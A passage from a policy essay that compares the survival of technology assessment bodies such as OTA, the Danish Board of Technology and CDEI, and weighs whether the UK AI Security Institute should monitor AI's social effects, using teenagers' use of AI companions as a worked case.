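Amo Houghton, a Republican who sat on OTA's board, proposed to keep it at $15 million a year and move it into the Library of Congress. According to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), the House first backed his version 228 to 201, then rejected the amendment containing it 214 to 213. Democrats protested that the leadership had ignored two of their members who were trying to vote. The leaders agreed to hold another vote the next day, which OTA won 220 to 204. The Congressional Research Service's history states that the amendment failed, but the Congressional Record's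 *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) lists every vote.

The Senate, however, set aside a similar proposal to save OTA on 20 July by 54 votes to 45, as COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reports. A week later, negotiators from the two chambers agreed to close OTA, and other members could then only accept or reject the whole spending bill. OTA shut on 29 September. Congress had stopped funding the office but didn't repeal the 1972 act, which was still in force in 2020.

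### Neutrality as a survival strategy

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, the political scientist Bruce Bimber gives the most influential account of how OTA lasted as long as it did. He connects the way experts behave to the institution they serve. A president's adviser has one boss and can share that boss's aims. OTA served two parties and dozens of committees that wanted different things, so any firm recommendation would have pleased some and angered others. After the crises of the 1970s, it learned to set out policy options with the arguments for each and leave the choice to politicians.

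OTA's neutrality earned it respect from both parties, but one leading congressman complained that he needed clear strategic advice and was getting a list of options. Members who admired OTA's reports could also pass a law without one. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) cites Bimber's observation that OTA's contribution was less "formalized or institutionalized" than that of Congress's other support agencies.

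On 22 June, immediately after voting to keep a smaller OTA, House members debated giving the Congressional Budget Office another $1.1 million. They had recently passed a law that depended on the office's estimates of what new federal requirements would cost states and local governments. One supporter said the law would "have no teeth" without those estimates, and nobody could say that a law depended on OTA in this way. Even Vic Fazio, who opposed this way of finding the money, thought the budget office needed at least $2.5 million more.

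A monitor of AI's effects would find it harder to stay neutral than the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did. OTA could describe three ways to regulate lie detectors without choosing one, but a monitor would have to choose a theory of influence before it could measure influence. Critics made a similar complaint about OTA, arguing that its claim to objectivity hid the value judgments it made when framing studies.

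### Other explanations for the closure

The simplest alternative explanation is that Republicans needed something to cut. AIP's *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995) reports that Senate leaders wanted to take $200 million out of Congress's $2.4 billion budget. Closing OTA would supply only 11% of that, but it made a better demonstration than trimming several agencies. Bimber himself titled his chapter on the abolition "Budget Politics in the 104th Congress". Saving money can't have been the only motive, though, since Fazio pointed out that the House bill was already $26 million under its spending limit.

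Ron Packard, the Republican in charge of that bill, argued that other agencies could do the same work. He also complained that OTA had "increased its mission to other areas beyond science", which is the best direct evidence that breadth counted against it. Others thought its reports came too late to be useful, or resented the missile studies. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* notes that the critics' objections in 1995 closely resembled those of the late 1960s and early 1970s, before OTA existed.

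Congress funded OTA for years even though it was broad, slow and controversial. Then an election changed the majority. The committee chairs OTA had mainly worked for lost their positions, and the many new members barely knew OTA existed. The change of majority probably explains the timing of OTA's closure, and OTA's lack of any indispensable job explains why the new majority chose to close it. Breadth may have contributed indirectly, because an office that helps many committees with many subjects may not be essential to any of them.

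### Other bodies

The Danish Board of Technology had a similarly broad task and a much closer relationship with the public. It was known for consensus conferences, in which ordinary citizens question experts and write their own conclusions. According to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, the network of European technology assessment bodies, the Board began as a temporary body in 1986 and became permanent and independent under a 1995 act.

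In late 2011, Danish politicians planned to close the Danish Board of Technology in the 2012 budget. Ulla Burchardt, who chaired the German parliament's committee on research and technology assessment, protested in an open letter, *Planned Closure of the Danish Board of Technology* (Burchardt, 2011). She called the Board a model for other countries and mentioned an international award it had won the year before. Her letter didn't save it, perhaps because its supporters abroad had no say in the Danish budget.

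A foundation took over the board's work in June 2012, with nine project managers and an expected turnover of about 9 million kroner (€1.2 million). It needs outside clients to pay for its projects. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* (2012) describes the foundation's plan to protect its independence by keeping projects at arm's length from their funders. This may protect the findings, but the foundation still can't do a study that no client will fund. A ten-year series on dependence on AI would need someone willing to pay for it every year.

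The UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) is the closest precedent for AISI, because it was a government body concerned with AI. Its original job included anticipating "gaps in the governance landscape", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board*. In September 2021, ministers told it to focus on carrying out the government's own data and AI policy. The statement in UK Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021) also announced that the CDEI would not be put on a statutory footing or report to Parliament separately from its department.

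The advisory board closed two years later without a public announcement. The government later said that members' terms had ended. In February 2024 ministers renamed the center the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit to reflect its work on tools for responsible AI adoption. In January 2025 they divided it among other teams. The unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) describes this as a way to put specialists closer to related work. The people who studied public attitudes, probably the unit's closest equivalent to monitors, moved to a team that works on digital inclusion.

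That October, an MP asked how many staff still did the unit's work. The reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025), put the unit's earlier size at about 33 full-time staff but gave no current figure. The center disappeared even though ministers had narrowed its mandate to fit their priorities.

Three technology assessment bodies with broad mandates have lasted more than thirty years. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) writes briefings for both Houses on any scientific subject that might come before them. It began in 1989 with charitable funding, and Parliament made it permanent in 2001. The German parliament's technology assessment office, TAB, dates from 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract, and members from every parliamentary group help steer it. The Dutch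 Rathenau Institute dates from 1986 and receives its funding through the education ministry. It advises parliament and government and tries to stimulate public debate.

| Body | Breadth | Main clients | Legal basis | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | Effects of any technology | Congressional committees | Act of Congress | Lost all funding in 1995 |
| Danish Board of Technology | Effects on people, society and the environment | Parliament and the public | Act of parliament | Abolished, with a self-funding foundation from 2012 |
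| CDEI | Governance of data and AI, then mainly government policy | Ministers | No statute | Split up in 2025 |
| POST | Any science or technology issue | Both Houses of Parliament | Parliamentary decision | Has lasted since 1989 |
| TAB | Effects of any technology | German parliament | Parliamentary rules and a contract | Has lasted since 1990 |
| Rathenau Institute | Technology and society | Parliament, government and the public | Ministerial decision | Has lasted since 1986 |

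### Does breadth explain who survived?

The breadth of these bodies' mandates explains very little about which ones survived. All six started with broad mandates, and three have survived. The only one whose mandate ministers deliberately narrowed is one of the three that closed.

The other explanations don't account for which bodies survived any better. Belonging to a parliament seems to have helped POST and TAB, but OTA belonged to one and closed, and the Flemish Parliament abolished its own technology institute at the start of 2013. The two bodies with their own acts both closed and none of the survivors has one, but that is almost certainly a coincidence. A law can make a body harder to abolish, but whoever controls the budget can still cut its funding. The number of clients doesn't explain survival either. TAB has worked for a single parliament since 1990, while the Danish board served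 both politicians and the public and still closed.

With so few cases, a neat pattern would prove little anyway. Imagine a characteristic that three of the six bodies share and that has no effect on survival. It would still have a one in ten chance of separating survivors from casualties perfectly, in one direction or the other. Somebody who tried four unrelated characteristics of this kind would have about a one in three chance of finding at least one perfect match:

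1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

The sample also contains no body that was narrow from the start, so it can't test the other half of the argument, that narrow technical bodies last. One American case does support that claim. In 2007, Congress abolished the Commerce Department's Technology Administration, which oversaw NIST, along with the Administration's technology policy office. NIST, whose technical work was narrower, survived. But the policy office promoted the competitiveness of American industry, so its closure is poor evidence about what happens to people who study social harm.

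The best explanation is that a body survives if the people who control its money would miss it. A law relied on the budget office's estimates, whereas most new members of Congress had never used OTA. This explanation is also somewhat suspect, because it is easy to decide after a closure that nobody important needed the body. But later events in Congress are consistent with it. From 2002, members who wanted technology assessments got them from the Government Accountability Office, the large agency that audits federal programs. It produced 16 by 2019, then opened a dedicated office with plans for 140 analysts. That year the House voted $6 million to revive OTA, but the final law left the money out. A broad task was apparently easier to fund inside an agency that Congress already relied on.

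### Whether narrowing protected the AI institutes

AISI and CAISI have both lasted well over a year since their governments narrowed their remits in 2025, and AISI is due to get another £120 million. The narrowing may well have helped CAISI. The commerce secretary who renamed it had complained about censorship in the name of security, and an institute that studied bias or misinformation would have been an obvious target. CAISI, with its security remit, has won support from both parties in Congress.

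The case is weaker in Britain. The previous government had made a conditional promise to fund AISI until the end of the decade, and the ministers who renamed it showed no sign of wanting to close it. AI-assisted attacks in 2026 would have made its cyber testers valuable whatever its name. Ministers had split up the remains of CDEI, in the same department, only three weeks before they renamed AISI, so a willingness to serve government priorities can't explain the two bodies' different fates. AISI more likely survived because few people anywhere could do its work, whereas other civil servants could take over CDEI's.

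A narrow remit hasn't protected CAISI's independence either. The administration has removed one director and reportedly stopped the center from publishing its assessments. The missile-defense dispute suggests why security testing is politically risky. Presidents care a lot about weapons and strategic technology, and a test result can embarrass them more directly than a survey of loneliness. In both countries the institute is also part of the executive branch, where it can lose its independence without any vote. In 2025, a single defense secretary abolished the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which had studied long-term military trends for half a century. The office later returned with a smaller budget.

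Whatever protection the narrowing gave, it had a cost, because an institute that survives by leaving out a subject is no help to anyone who needs to know about that subject. Some invented figures show how much depends on the size of the protection. Suppose an institute with a narrow remit has a 90% chance of lasting ten years, and that adding social monitoring would cut this to 60%. Call the value of ten years of model testing T and the value of ten years of monitoring M, and ignore anything an institute achieves before it closes. The broad remit is then better if:

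0.6 × (T + M) > 0.9 × T

That is true only if monitoring is worth more than half as much as testing. If the broad remit cut the chance of survival only to 80%, monitoring would need to be worth just an eighth as much as testing. Six technology assessment bodies can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

The comparison with the Congressional Budget Office suggests that monitoring would be more likely to survive if a law depended on its results. For example, Parliament could require a review of the rules on AI companions whenever the share of teenagers who use one every day rose above a set level. Ministers would then need the figure every year and would notice if the institute stopped producing it. But the companies that sell companions would have a strong reason to dispute how the institute measured it.

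## The case for and against a monitoring duty, and ways to divide the work

A law that depended on how many teenagers use AI companions would need somebody to produce the figure every year. Supporters of a monitoring duty would give jobs like this to an AI safety institute, and their case has four premises:

1. AI's effects on society are serious enough that governments should keep track of them.
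2. No other body measures them.
3. Measuring them requires knowledge of what the most advanced models can do.
4. Ministers listen to an institute inside government.

The case against also has four:

1. Monitoring would take scarce technical staff away from testing models.
2. The subject is political and could cost an institute its funding or its access to models.
3. Other bodies hold the data.
4. A security body has no public standing to judge how a society should live with AI.

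Some of these premises already look weaker. Only a few monitoring tasks require a model tester's knowledge, and the breadth of technology assessment bodies' work explains little about which ones closed. The premise about data is mostly right, at least for jobs.

The two cases can also be partly reconciled. If the supporters' premises are true, an institute should contribute to monitoring, but it doesn't follow that it should run the surveys. If other bodies collected the data, the institute would need to divert very few of its own staff.

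Ministers listen to AISI. On 30 November 2026, Burnham quoted its letter to a committee of MPs. The Straits Times reports that the letter also warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham announced a new AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street. But AISI was writing about its own specialty, and a letter from AISI about loneliness among teenagers might carry less weight than one from a children's charity.

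### Whether anyone else measures loss of influence

Statistical agencies count jobs, tribunals record appeals, and academics have surveyed people who confide in chatbots, so the claim that nobody else measures AI's effects is false. The claim is much closer to the truth for loss of influence. The *Tracking AI Influence* dashboard and the study by Sharma and colleagues are only partial attempts to measure it. No official body appears to test every year whether government staff still catch an AI's mistakes, or whether the public can still change what an institution does.

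Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights came close to asking for such a duty in September 2026. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* calls for an independent statutory body to monitor AI harms and risks, take up people's concerns and penalize companies. The committee also argues that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful human involvement, and the hypothetical benefits office shows why.

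The proposed body would still need its own measurements, because it couldn't learn enough from complaints. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports that the committee found people often don't know when AI is affecting them. People can't complain about effects they haven't noticed, and complaints might rise simply because the public had become better informed.

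Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, object that one body for every sector could lack the specialist knowledge to understand how each sector uses AI. This is a stronger objection to a single regulator than to a single monitor, because a single monitor could usefully compare hospitals with benefits offices. However, a monitor would need a doctor's help to plant a realistic error in a hospital letter. Ministers had until 14 November to answer the committee. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed with no commitments.

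The wider debate about AISI has mostly been about power over developers. In October, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether AISI was still fit for purpose and described it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. The next month, the Commons business committee proposed a separate regulator that could pause risky training and block releases. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists the ten weaknesses the committee found in Britain's safeguards. They include a lack of access powers, incident reports and whistleblower protections, but not the failure to measure slow changes in how people live and work.

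In a speech that month, Narayan, the AI minister, called dependence on foreign technology a question of "democratic power", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*. He argued that a state that can't control the technology it relies on can't give its people control over it either. That seems right, but a state could also control its AI very well while its citizens lost control over the state, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Narayan's proposals were about cyber defence and serious incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that even these came with "no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

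The gap is real, but that alone doesn't mean AISI should fill it. Computer Weekly reports that the regulators who gave evidence to the human rights committee would rather have a body that coordinates their work than a single super-regulator. That body could commission the missing measurements from whoever is best at making them.

### What the work would take from model testing

Comments by Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, support both sides. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, he points out that some risks appear only once companies and agencies are using a system, which is a reason to monitor. But he also says that public institutions aren't adding AI safety staff as fast as private companies are expanding their AI research. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and Mint's *AI oversight* reports that many took a pay cut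 to join, so AISI would struggle to replace any it moved to monitoring.

The number of technical staff AISI would have to move to monitoring depends on who does the work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program needs 12 people: five to run surveys, three to do fieldwork, two to obtain and link government records, and two model testers to plan realistic errors and score new chatbots. If AISI hired the first ten from universities and statistical offices, it would divert two testers, or about 2% of its technical staff. If it gave all 12 jobs to testers, it would divert about 12% and probably get worse surveys. If each person cost £150,000 a year, and surveys and trials cost another £2 million, the program would cost £3.8 million a year, about 6% of AISI's £66 million budget.

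The objection is therefore weak if it is about the number of testers, but more convincing if it is about directors' time, because directors will always see a rogue agent as more urgent than a survey.

A security body is also an awkward place for social researchers to work. Mint describes AISI's staff as bound by strict non-disclosure agreements. Wallich adds that slow and restrictive security clearance can stop experts who haven't lived in Britain for long from sharing what they know in classified settings. A survey of chatbot users needs very little secrecy, so its researchers would avoid these problems if they worked elsewhere.

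Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to do more than test models before release, but they call its technical staff "its most critical asset" and warn against overstretching them. They want it to concentrate on work where it can add unique value, such as helping to set the standards that British firms must meet to check AI for critical infrastructure, or researching ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They advise it not to become a research funder, though AISI's grants have come closer to addressing gradual disempowerment than its own published research has.

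Cavanaugh and Camilleri's test of unique value is a good way to sort monitoring tasks. Many organizations can survey 2,000 people about their friendships, but few can judge how an unreleased chatbot will respond to a lonely user. They also acknowledge that helping British firms become trusted providers would take "a conscious political decision to widen its mandate". A permanent duty to monitor society would need at least as clear a decision.

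### Who may choose the indicators

Suppose a shy 15-year-old talks to an AI companion for two hours every night. She has made a friend at school by practicing conversations on it, but she tells an interviewer that she wants to stop using it and can't. An institute that measured hours of use would classify her as at risk. If it counted friends, it would classify her as doing well, and if it asked what she wants, it would classify her as dependent. Each measure rests on an assumption about what a good adolescence is, and model testers have no special training in that.

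When Kyle renamed AISI, he said its scientists were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". Deciding what counts as dependence is much the same.

But unelected statisticians routinely make such decisions. The usual unemployment rate, for example, leaves out people who want a job but aren't looking for one. People mostly accept this because the definition is public and rarely changes, and because the statisticians don't decide who gets benefits. AISI, by contrast, keeps many of its testing methods confidential, and ministers could tell it to drop an indicator they disliked. This objection counts against AISI as it is now, but a law and a published method could answer much of it.

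Independence would help too. When ministers were still drafting an AI bill, the Tony Blair Institute argued in a report that AISI should become an arm's-length body devoted to science and resist calls to become a regulator, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*. A body that doesn't enforce limits has less reason to choose indicators that make enforcement look successful.

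The business committee would divide the work differently, with ministers deciding which risks society should accept, AISI supplying technical evidence, and the new regulator enforcing the rules. This leaves the final decision to people voters can remove, but the way a risk is defined can determine the outcome before ministers consider it. If ministers decided to act once 5% of teenagers depended on AI companions, the share might be 3% under a strict definition of dependence and 12% under a loose one.

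Members of the public could help choose what to measure. Computer Weekly's *Lords Holmes warns of increasingly urgent need to regulate AI* reports that Hannah Perry of the think tank Demos fears AI could end up "removing and disempowering the public" and wants a deliberative platform where ordinary people can influence digital rights and principles. ECNL's *Innovation thrives when rights come first*, a submission to the human rights inquiry, supports AI safety institutes as part of continuing oversight and calls for affected groups to take part. A panel that included teenagers could say which changes would worry its members. Statisticians could then write the questions, and a parliamentary committee could approve them for ten years so a new minister couldn't quietly change them.

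The monitor should publish several indicators of dependence separately rather than combine them into one score. A parent who cares about hours of use and a psychologist who cares about friendships could then both use the figures, even if they disagree about what counts as dependence.

An institute's public standing can also affect whether people agree to take part in its research. Parents might let a health researcher interview their child about loneliness but refuse a government security institute.

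### Four arrangements and one case

A government could give its institute a full monitoring duty, limit it to human studies and maps of AI use, ask it to supply forecasts to bodies that monitor, or restrict it to testing models. AI companions among teenagers are a good case for comparing them. The AI Security Institute is particularly concerned about young people's emotional dependence, but its trial and survey covered only adults. Suppose the share of British 13- to 17-year-olds who talk to a companion every day rises from 4% to 12% in two years. (These figures are invented too.)

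| Arrangement | Who notices | Who measures | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full monitoring duty | AISI, through a yearly survey | AISI | AISI, unless ministers object |
| Human studies and use maps | AISI, if it happens to map companions | AISI, usually once | AISI and its co-authors |
| Forecasts for other bodies | AISI, before use spreads | A statistical or health agency | That agency, on a date fixed in advance |
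| Model testing alone | Parents, teachers, charities or journalists | Anyone who can pay for a study | Whoever did the study |

Who could act on the problem hardly changes from one arrangement to another, so the table has no column for it. The arrangements differ in how soon those people would hear about the problem and how good their evidence would be. Developers could alter their products, schools could warn pupils, and ministers could propose laws. Regulators could use their existing powers, and the Online Safety Act already covers some areas, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety Tests*. But the communications and data regulators, Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, can't approve or refuse new AI products in advance, as Computer Weekly points out. The human rights committee wants to ban some uses of AI that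 infer people's emotions and would leave the details to a public consultation. Depending on how Parliament drafted it, such a ban could cover a companion that reads a teenager's mood.

Under a *full monitoring duty*, AISI would survey teenagers every year and follow some of them as they grew up. A sample of 2,000 would be easily large enough to detect a rise in daily companion use from 4% to 12%, but it would reveal much less about the teenagers in most trouble. By the second year, the sample would include about 240 daily users, and if a tenth of them were dependent, only 24 dependent teenagers. To study them, AISI would need a much larger sample or records from the companion companies. AISI would also publish figures that could hurt the companies whose models it wanted to test.

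*Human studies and use maps* are close to what AISI does now. With them, AISI could find out who uses companions and how the companions affect them, but not whether either was changing. Experiments on children would be difficult, because an ethics committee would probably not let researchers assign 13-year-olds to a very warm companion for a month. Researchers could instead ask willing teenagers who already used one to stop for a fortnight. That would reveal something about attachment but miss anyone who couldn't bring themselves to stop.

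If AISI supplied *forecasts to other bodies*, it would look for features that might make companions more appealing, such as warmth, memory and a natural voice. It already has some of the tools. In June 2026, AISI released RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask, in text and speech and in five languages. It also partners with the voice company ElevenLabs on the security and societal implications of voice AI. If these tests suggested that cheap, convincing voice companions were a year away, a health agency could add questions to a survey of children while only 4% used companions every day.

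The *Frontier AI Trends Report* could carry such forecasts. The UK government says the report is becoming a regular publication and isn't meant to recommend policy, which suits a body that supplies evidence for others to use. But a forecast of what companions will be able to do doesn't predict whether teenagers will like them. An overworked agency might also ignore the warning. Ministers could require the agency to reply publicly within three months, so that a refusal to measure would at least be on record.

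With *model testing alone*, AISI might find that an AI companion encouraged users to stay up late talking to it, and the developer might fix that, which would help every teenager who used it. But if the companion passed every test and teenagers just enjoyed talking to it, nobody would be responsible for noticing that an eighth of the country's teenagers now did so every day. A teacher might notice that many of her students did, but she couldn't tell whether her school was unusual.

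The forecasting arrangement looks best for companions, because it uses what AISI knows and leaves the survey to people who know how to question children. It would also work for jobs. It works badly for loss of influence, because no agency has a survey that could include the questions. If AISI warned that AI would soon draft benefits decisions so well that staff would stop reading them, no agency would be responsible for checking whether they had. AISI could design the first trial with planted errors, run it in a few departments, and then hand it to a body such as the National Audit Office, which already has a legal right to examine departments' records.
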